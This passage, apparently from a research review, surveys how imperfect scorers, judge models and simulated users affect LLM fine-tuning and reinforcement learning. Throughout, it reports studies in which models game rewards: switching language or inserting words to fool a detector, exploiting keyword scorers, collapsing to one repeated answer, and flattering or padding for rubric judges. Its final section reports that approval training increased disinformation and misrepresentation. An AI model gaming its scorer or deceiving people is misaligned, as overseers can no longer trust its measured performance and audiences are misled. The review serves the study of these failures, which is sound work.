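| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Halving the precision halved the gain, and the model still improved when three quarters of its examples were wrong. If the model had fitted its data perfectly, as we assumed in the worked example, training on a set in which half the examples were right would have made it right half the time, but it reached about 24%. After one round of light fine-tuning, a model matches its training data only partly, especially on problems it has not seen. Wrong programs also fail in many different ways, which probably makes their faults harder to learn than a single mistake that the scorer always accepts.

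The opposite error is a false rejection, in which the scorer rejects a good output. To compare the two errors, Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed the result by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.63. Making a quarter of the accepted programs wrong lowered the result by 1.58 points, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.23.

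Wrong programs did harm beyond displacing correct ones. In a repeat of the experiment, removing a quarter of the correct programs without replacing them lowered performance by 0.91 points, which could be chance. Replacing them with wrong programs lowered it by 2.17 points. A developer who is unsure about a candidate would therefore do better to discard it, provided enough good ones remain.

That condition matters because the experiment kept the same number of training examples for every problem. The model had written more correct programs than the training set needed, so when the scorer rejected one, another could take its place. But a scorer that rejected every correct solution to the hardest problems would remove those problems from training.

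Sampling more candidates did not make up for a poor filter. Raising the number of programs sampled per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when the filter required programs to pass every test. The same increase added 0.31 points, indistinguishable from zero, when the filter accepted programs that passed at least half the tests but not all. The strict filter with 8 samples also beat the looser one with 32.

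However, a strict pass mark guarantees precision only if the tests are sound. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found substantial gaps in the correctness and completeness of tests written by a model. Moderately relaxing the requirement to pass every test recovered useful solutions and added two to four points, but only when the tests were varied and complex enough. This may be because faulty tests reject every good solution to some problems. Zhou and colleagues had ruled out this kind of false rejection by design.

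### Why reinforcement learning responds differently

In filtered fine-tuning, a false rejection leaves a good output out of the training set. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns to avoid that output. Zhou and colleagues tested this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

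Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes eight outputs and all are right. A perfect scorer gives each a reward of 1, so no reward differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the group. If the scorer wrongly rejects two, the average falls to 0.75. The six accepted outputs get an advantage of 0.58 and the two rejected ones get −1.73, so training pushes the model away from two correct outputs. The scorer cannot wrongly accept an output in this group because all eight are right.

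The measurements fit this explanation. With a correct scorer, 49% of groups gave no learning signal. That share fell to 14% when the scorer rejected a quarter of right outputs, and to 37% when it accepted a quarter of wrong outputs. False rejections therefore produced the most training, but much of it was in the wrong direction. The models' own outputs scored 0.696 on the correct tests after training with the correct scorer, 0.629 with false acceptances and 0.608 with false rejections.

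It remains unclear whether false rejections or false acceptances do more harm on new problems. The model trained with false rejections scored 1.90 points lower than the one trained with false acceptances, but the interval runs from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 points higher. False rejections do almost no harm in filtered fine-tuning, but the experiment shows that this does not carry over to other training methods.

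Random errors can do surprisingly little harm under reinforcement learning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on short Python problems. For a random share *p* of groups, they reversed every test result, which also reverses every advantage *A*. The average learning signal then becomes:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

Reversing 20% of groups reduces the average signal to 60% of its strength but leaves its direction correct. With 20% reversed, the model's average score stayed within one point of the 0.890 it reached with correct tests, and with 30% reversed it fell by about two points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points.

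Errors made by real judge models did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge that predicted their results, the trained model's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. The untrained model scored 0.487 and training with correct tests raised this to 0.900, so training with the small judge produced just over half of that improvement. Each judge was used in only one training run. The judges also differed in both how often they were wrong and the pattern of their mistakes, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

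In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect scorer. They used reinforcement learning to train two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect scorer, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, similar final level |
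| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two keywords had different effects because each was associated with a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote computer code that it could not run, then made up the result. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding a pattern usually caused collapse if the pattern was common when training began and was associated with worse answers than average. Rare patterns associated with worse answers tended to disappear.

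A scorer's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the models trained with it. One scorer accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Another accepted them only above or only below it, which roughly halved the range of errors it let through. The one-sided scorer produced worse models, because training with it pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

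False rejections also led the models to game the score in odd ways. When the scorer rejected correct answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software.

These results seem to conflict with the GRPO experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which false rejections lowered the training outputs' quality slightly more than false acceptances did. The results probably differ because the model could learn to cause errors only in the arithmetic experiment. Zhou and colleagues fixed the rate of each type of error at about 25%. In the arithmetic experiment, the model could earn more false acceptances by changing its answers, and the scorer that accepted near misses was accepting almost all wrong answers by about step 50.

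### Judges that miss more as the model improves

A judge model's errors depend on which model wrote the answers, unlike planted errors, which are the same for every model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, gave school mathematics problems to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged the solutions without the answer key, which the researchers used to check its judgements. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Beyond 7 billion parameters, the differences were within the margin of error.

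Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to subtler and more convincing mistakes. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes overall, which works in the other direction. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula that combines the two effects, assuming the scorer accepts every right answer:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − a) × e / (a + (1 − a) × e)

Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *e* the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts. With a hypothetical accuracy of 30% and *e* at 0.12, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 22%. If accuracy rises to 75% and *e* stays the same, that share falls to 4%. If *e* also rises to 0.55, it falls only to 15%, and most of the benefit of having a better model write the training data is lost.

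A stronger judge accepted far fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, with a 7-billion-parameter student model, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which means it rejected roughly 15% of the right ones.

Rajput and colleagues count these false rejections as a serious cost because the system they studied saves money by answering most questions with a small model, and each rejection sends the question to an expensive model instead. Filtered fine-tuning discards rejected answers, so the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that this kind of judge would be a good choice if it leaves enough answers for each problem.

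The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter student in a loop. A stronger model wrote new answers to the problems on which the judge had rejected the student's work, and the student was fine-tuned on these corrections. Throughout training, the judge estimated that about 3% of the system's delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. A judge that has accepted an answer is unlikely to reject it on a second reading, so its estimate leaves out most of the wrong answers it accepted.

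This loop trained the student to imitate a teacher on selected problems, not to learn from its own accepted outputs. It made the student worse, as did every other combination of student and teacher in the paper. The false acceptances cannot have caused the harm directly, because accepted answers never entered the training data. Rajput and colleagues attribute the decline to the small selection of hard problems and the change of style. They ran only one training seed, so the exact course of the decline may not repeat, but the gap between 3% and at least 14% is too large for variation between seeds to matter much.

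These experiments tested true self-training only in a simple artificial classification task, where the scorer accepted every answer in one region of the data. The final error in delivered answers was 33% with no training, 30% when the model trained on corrections and its own accepted answers, and 25% when it trained on corrections alone. Adding accepted answers made training less effective, but still better than none. The flaw was built into the scorer, so the result illustrates a mechanism but provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in language models.

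### Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority

A developer with no answer key could treat the model's most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tried this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), using reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32, and 0 otherwise.

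This worked well at first. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems roughly doubled, and in the early stages it rose about as fast as it did when training used the true answers. On two of the three training sets, the best result was also close to the one reached with true answers.

On the third and hardest training set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement. When the model was trained with the true answers instead, accuracy kept improving past this point. The same collapse happened on one of the easier sets after longer training.

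*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains the rise and fall with a simple calculation. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, one ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, and real updates move part of the way there. Suppose a wrong answer has a 45% chance and the right one 40%, so the wrong answer is the likely majority. With a factor of 2, ideal updates raise its probability to 62%, then 77%, then 87%. Training thus makes the model more certain of whatever it already preferred, which raises accuracy as long as its preferences are mostly right.

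Experiments on single problems support this. The researchers trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence. The correctness of its most likely answer changed in only three cases. They also compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and all of them produced the same rise and fall. Better settings only delayed the decline, to about 1,000 steps at most. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided collapse, apparently because the model could settle on an answer to each one without changing its general behaviour.

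Updating the labels as the model changes seems to be part of the problem. When Shafayat and colleagues kept the original model's majority answers fixed as labels, training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Filtered fine-tuning with a frozen scorer is more like this version than the one that collapsed. Letting each new model judge its own outputs would be closer to the unstable version.

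Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, so a model may be able to improve by judging its own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used preference optimisation on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged each of its own solutions several times, and the researchers kept only clear verdicts. One round of training raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% when the labels came from true answers. A second round with true answers raised the self-judged model's score to 53.2%, so the earlier mistakes were not permanent.

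How much self-judging helped depended on the model's size. A version with 1 billion parameters barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. A version with 12 billion parameters, using several rounds of feedback and revision, reached 52.8% with self-judging, close to the 53.6% reached with true answers.

### Checklists for open-ended answers

Unit tests can't check medical advice, so developers often score it against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A judge model decided which items an answer satisfied. One version of the training used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then graded the answers again, and its grades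 were not used in training.

With the weak judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the checklist items for which the model had newly gained credit. In medical training, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% by the end. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

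A test before training would have made the weak judge look much safer. In only 10% of its decisions on the untrained model's medical answers, the judge gave credit that most of the panel would have refused. It typically did so when an answer met half of a two-part requirement, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

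Using a stronger judge did not make up for an incomplete checklist. When the panel of three models used the checklist, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge on 86% of questions. Without the checklist, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. This imbalance plausibly explains why the answers became longer and less accurate, though the researchers did not test this by changing the weights.

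The panel's grades are more reliable than the weak judge's, but they can still be wrong. They agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but the panel's three language models may miss the same errors as the weak judge. Each version was also trained only once.

### From checkable tasks to conversations

Selection works the same way whether the output is a program or a reply to a customer, so the distinction between random and patterned errors should apply to conversations too. Averaging over rollouts reduces only the random errors. A simulated customer who is satisfied by any confident promise makes a patterned error, like the scorer that accepted every answer containing "python". The model can learn to make such promises, which may accompany worse service.

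The exact drops in performance will not be the same for models trained on conversational replies. Precision is harder to define for replies than for programs, which either pass their tests or fail. A reply can be kind, slightly wrong and useful at once, and people may disagree about whether it was good. The 1.58-point drop also comes from one round of training on varied programming mistakes, and several rounds on one consistent flaw could cause a much larger drop.

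The finding that false rejections do almost no harm is especially risky to apply to conversations. In the programming experiment, every problem kept some correct solutions for the model to learn from. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules do not allow, and the model writes three honest refusals and one false promise. If the simulated customer is unhappy with every refusal, the filter rejects all three and the model trains only on the false promise.

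In a conversation, the model's words can also influence the judge model or simulated person providing the score. Flattery may well raise a judge's rating or a simulated person's satisfaction, though it cannot make a broken program pass its unit tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways models exploit judges that grade by checklist, and notes that these are harder to detect than breaking an explicit rule. In SOTOPIA-π, GPT-4's ratings of role-played conversations rose more than people's ratings did, which suggests that model and human ratings can diverge in ordinary social exchanges.

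Developers can measure a scorer's errors in conversation by comparing its verdicts with what happens to real people, but a single check before training may not be enough. The weak medical judge looked acceptable on the untrained model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini caught most of the smallest model's mistakes, so that check would have missed the errors that training later made common.

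## Does training against simulated people help real ones?

What an assistant learns from simulated conversations depends on how the simulated person behaves. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained assistants that differed only in their user simulator and had 283 people compare them (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026). An assistant trained against a language model told to play a user did no better with people than the untrained assistant. An assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages did better than both.

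### The comparison with people

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small assistants, starting from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model far weaker than the assistants most people now use. Each simulated conversation ran for up to five turns. Two judge models then scored it for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the average score as the reward for training with GRPO. They used the same judges, judge instructions and starting model throughout.

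The role-playing simulator was Qwen2.5-14B, prompted to act as a human user with a certain goal. Suh and colleagues took the prompt from CollabLLM. The fine-tuned simulator started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and learned to predict the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT.

Participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the reply they preferred and continued from it. Ties count as half a win in the table.

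| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

A 58% win rate is a modest gain, since people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply about two times in five. The interval for the role-play result also includes a small benefit.

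Some of the advantage could come from the opening messages, because the role-playing model wrote its own, whereas conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with a real user's message.

### Personas, size and real openings

WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, helps separate these effects. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three judge models that were not used in training check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements. Suh and colleagues used WildBench to test two more versions of role-play, one with real opening messages and one that also gave the simulated user a persona, such as an impatient person or a careless typist. They also trained an assistant without a simulator by having it write single replies to real conversations from WildChat.

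| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single replies to real conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. Personas added 1.1 points, but the assistant trained with them won only 51.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained without them, a margin that could be due to chance. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects how the simulated users behaved after their first message.

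The benchmark somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because its conversations and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat users. The advantage was largest in open-ended work, at 12.9 points for creative writing. The researchers found no significant difference in mathematics and coding.

Replacing the role-playing model with a larger, newer one didn't help significantly. Training against Qwen3-32B with personas produced an assistant that met 59.2% of requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original simulator. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, though only the step to 32 billion made a clear difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluent messages but not more typical ones, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more of how people write.

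The last row of the table weakens the case for simulation. The assistant trained on single replies to real conversations effectively tied with the one trained against the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of direct comparisons. Only the assistant trained against the 32-billion-parameter simulator met clearly more of the requirements. WildBench suits training on single replies, since it also scores one reply to a fixed conversation and gives no credit for a question that helps later. But the researchers did not test the single-reply assistant on people, so a developer with enough real conversations may still be able to get much of the benefit without simulating anyone.

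### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained against, including a second fine-tuned simulator built from later WildChat conversations. The scores are out of 100 and come from the judges used in training.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
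|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-playing simulator added 20 points when the assistant was tested with that same simulator, but only 12 with either fine-tuned simulator. Training with a fine-tuned simulator added at least 20 points in all three tests. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

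Testing with an unfamiliar simulator gives a useful warning, but it can still overstate the benefit. In that test, the judges scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people could hardly tell the two apart. The results aren't directly comparable because people worked on different tasks, but the simulator may have been too easy and the judges too generous.

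### Why cooperative users teach the wrong habits

In reinforcement learning, the simulated user is the environment, so it determines what happens after each reply. Models role-playing as users tend to give clear, predictable answers, while real people rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and lose patience. An assistant trained only with role-play gets little practice at recovering from such turns, and each one can take the conversation further from what the assistant saw in training. In the tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between an assistant trained on it and one trained on role-play with real openings grew as conversations got longer.

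Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulated users differ from people. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same assistant. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the assistant changes airline bookings and shop orders. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulated customers also gave more details at once and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The study did not train any assistants, so it doesn't show how these differences would affect one trained with simulated users.

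An invented example shows how a mismatch can teach the wrong choice. Suppose a finished draft satisfies 60% of users. A clarifying question satisfies 90% of those who answer it and 20% of those who don't. If a share *a* of users answer, the question satisfies:

0.9 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.7 × a

The question is better than the draft only if more than 57% of users answer it. If 95% of simulated users answer, the question satisfies 86.5% of them and training favours it. But if only 40% of real users answer, it satisfies 48% of them, and the assistant has learned the worse option. Extra rollouts would make training favour the question more consistently. Fine-tuning on filtered outputs would favour it for the same reason, although Suh and colleagues did not test that method.

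### How researchers make simulators more realistic

The fine-tuned simulator was trained the same way as UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue*. UserLM is a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies. Given a short summary of what the user wants and the conversation so far, it predicts the user's next message or a marker that ends the chat.

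They first measured realism by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to what people actually wrote:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier text) )

*N* is the number of tokens in the users' messages. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM scored 7.4, while the best prompted model in the comparison scored 20.8.

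Six further tests looked at behaviour. The table compares UserLM with GPT-4o playing a user and, where possible, with real users.

| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the stated goal (lower is better) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the chat at the right point (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |
| A detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
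| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | |
| Keeping to the original goal | 71.0% | 94.7% | |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question in most cases, as an assistant would.

When UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in mathematics and coding tasks, a GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues see the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, but they didn't run the same tasks with human users. UserLM also gave the assistant less of the necessary information than the GPT-4o simulator did (about 76%, compared with 85%) and often added its own demands. A poor simulator can also make an assistant fail, so the lower score doesn't show that UserLM behaves more like a real user.

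In the customer-service study, UserLM scored 62.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to people, while the best general model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and people compared with one another scored 92.7. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results of such specialised simulators to difficulty following complex role-play instructions. Training a simulator on general chats seems to help with general chats, but a developer building a booking assistant would probably need recordings of customers making bookings. Better prompting may not be enough, since one simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test when the researchers rewrote its prompt using their findings about people.

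Turing-RL takes a different approach to training the simulator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gave a judge model a user's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one generated. The judge rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be the real one, with 7 favouring the generated message. The reward for a rating *s* was:

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

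Ratings of 6 and 7 therefore earn no more than a 5. The researchers added this cap because early versions gamed the judge by writing messages that it rated as more human than the real ones. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward after supervised fine-tuning.

In a further test, 360 people tried to pick out the real message, giving 600 judgements for each version of the simulator on each type of text. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. On Reddit comments, people chose Turing-RL's version 50% of the time, compared with 41% for the simulator trained only with supervised fine-tuning. On chat messages, the fine-tuned simulator was already close to 50%, at 49%, and Turing-RL scored 57%. That higher score may mean that Turing-RL's messages fit people's idea of human writing better than real messages do.

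Judging one message at a time also fails to measure variety. A simulator could write a believable message every time and still produce far too few impatient or confused users, a weakness that seems to have hurt role-play training. Perplexity is more sensitive to missing variety, because it rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to something people wrote. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant against Turing-RL, so nobody yet knows whether its realism would improve one.

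A more practical test is whether a simulator provokes the same failures as real users. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to spot simulated users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and used preference optimisation to replace the messages that revealed a user was simulated. They report that problem rates in simulated and real conversations were strongly correlated. They used the simulator to test chatbots, not to train them. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

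Surface resemblance seems to matter less. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of realism with the benchmark results of the assistants they trained. Simulators that matched people in message length, meaning and when they ended the chat tended to produce better assistants, but matching word length or use of capital letters made no consistent difference.

### When role-played partners did help

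Training through role-play has produced gains with real people in other studies. The clearest recent case is *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to ask questions before writing a prompt for an image generator. A Gemini model played the user and had a full description of the image, while the assistant saw a request with up to 15 details removed. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the assistant's final prompt. In simulation, that share rose from 27.7% to 78.2% when the assistant could ask one question per missing detail. It did not rise when the assistant could ask no questions, so the assistant had not simply become better at guessing.

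The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate pictures over 456 rounds. On a measure of similarity, images moved 0.016 closer to the target with the trained assistant and 0.009 closer with the untrained one. People using the trained assistant also answered fewer questions (2.8 on average, compared with 4.9) and finished about 94 seconds sooner, although each question was longer.

This simulator was unrealistically patient and answered every question. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained another assistant against simulated users who might stop answering at any point. That assistant did slightly worse than the first, even in tests with impatient simulated users.

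The task probably explains much of the difference from the writing study. A role-playing model can report facts more easily than it can imitate a person's taste. In the picture task, the simulated user only had to report facts about a picture accurately, and the score measured whether those facts reached the prompt. Real participants also had a fixed picture to consult. In a writing task, people may change their minds as they read, and their taste determines what they ask for next.

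Liao and colleagues' bargaining experiments fit this explanation, since the gains with people came mostly from following rules that were the same for simulated and human partners. *UserRL* (2025) also reports that trained models tended to do better with real users than with simulated ones, but the real users were five computer science students who mainly checked the model's questions and guesses against known answers.

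CollabLLM is harder to reconcile, because it used the same role-play prompt for similar writing tasks and people still preferred the resulting model. Its model was larger, and its reward included more than a judge's rating of helpfulness. Its participants each rated the one assistant they worked with, while participants in Suh and colleagues' study compared two replies at every turn. People choosing between single replies may undervalue a question whose benefit comes later. Both studies' estimates are also imprecise enough to be consistent with a small benefit from role-play. Training an assistant on each combination of the two rewards and two simulators, then testing all four on the same people, would settle more than further comparisons between papers.

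### A realistic person can still approve of the wrong thing

A simulated score can differ from the true outcome for two reasons:

simulated score − true outcome = (simulated score − real person's approval) + (real person's approval − true outcome)

A more realistic simulator reduces the first difference but not the second, which is between what people approve of and what is good for them or others. If people like flattery, even a perfect simulation of them will reward it.

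The study with 283 people mainly addresses the first difference. The researchers changed the simulator, kept the judges the same, and measured success by which reply people preferred. They didn't check whether a personal statement won its writer a place, or whether a blog post's claims were true.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, fine-tuned simulators to write a private rating of the assistant, from 1 to 5, before each message. Assistants trained with reinforcement learning on these ratings performed about as well as those trained with a separate judge, using less than half the computation. The simulators learned from ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro had estimated from real users' messages. It found criticism in 14% of users' messages after their first, and praise in 1%. The other 85% were neutral, so the messages give little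 direct evidence of what most users thought.

Customer service shows both differences. GPT-5.1's judgements didn't match people's judgements of the same conversations. It rated the assistant as much more human-like and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People's judgements also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check of whether the database ended in the required state. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Some of these were probably successes, because the check rejects valid alternatives and some of its tasks contain mistakes. In others, the customer may have had no way of seeing that the booking was wrong. A simulator that copied those customers perfectly would rate the same conversations as successes, and training on its ratings would make such conversations more common.

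## When does a higher success score come with deception or manipulation?

When several groups trained models on the approval of simulated people, false or manipulative messages usually became more common as the score rose. In some experiments the increase was a few messages in a thousand, and in others almost every message became false or manipulative. The size of the increase seems to depend on how long training continued and how reliably false messages raised the score.

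### Two messages and twenty simulated people

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applied filtered fine-tuning to three tasks in which messages compete for approval: selling electronics, campaigning for US congressional candidates and posting about the news.

1. Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article and wrote two messages about it. The instructions told the model to stay faithful to the source.
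2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, each with a short biography, and chose the message that each would buy from, vote for or like. One of the sample biographies is that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers kept the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the winners from 1,024 products, candidates or articles.

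This is one round of best-of-2 followed by fine-tuning. The score is a vote on a single message, with no rollout. In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

Trained and untrained models then competed for the simulated audience's votes on 1,024 new items per task. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

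| Task | Qwen, filtered fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, filtered fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o also checked the messages for harmful content. The next table shows the share it flagged, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

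| Type of message | Model | Untrained | Filtered fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Populism in elections | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
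| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
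| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Some of the flagged messages were plainly false. One pitch for a watch case described a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. But the disinformation check tested only whether a message contained numbers missing from the source, so it would miss false claims without numbers and flag true figures that the model had added from general knowledge. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which need not be deceptive.

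### How large were the harms?

The relative increases look large partly because the starting rates were low. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was from about nine pitches in 1,024 to 15. If the two sets of pitches were independent samples, a difference of that size could easily be chance. By the same test, only Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 41 with filtered fine-tuning and 49 with text feedback, is well beyond chance. The standard deviations in the paper don't show whether the increases are due to chance, because they come from repeating the check three times on the same messages.

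The changes are more consistent in direction than in size. Of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model, 18 show an increase. Both exceptions involve Llama's posts, which won more votes after training but contained less disinformation.

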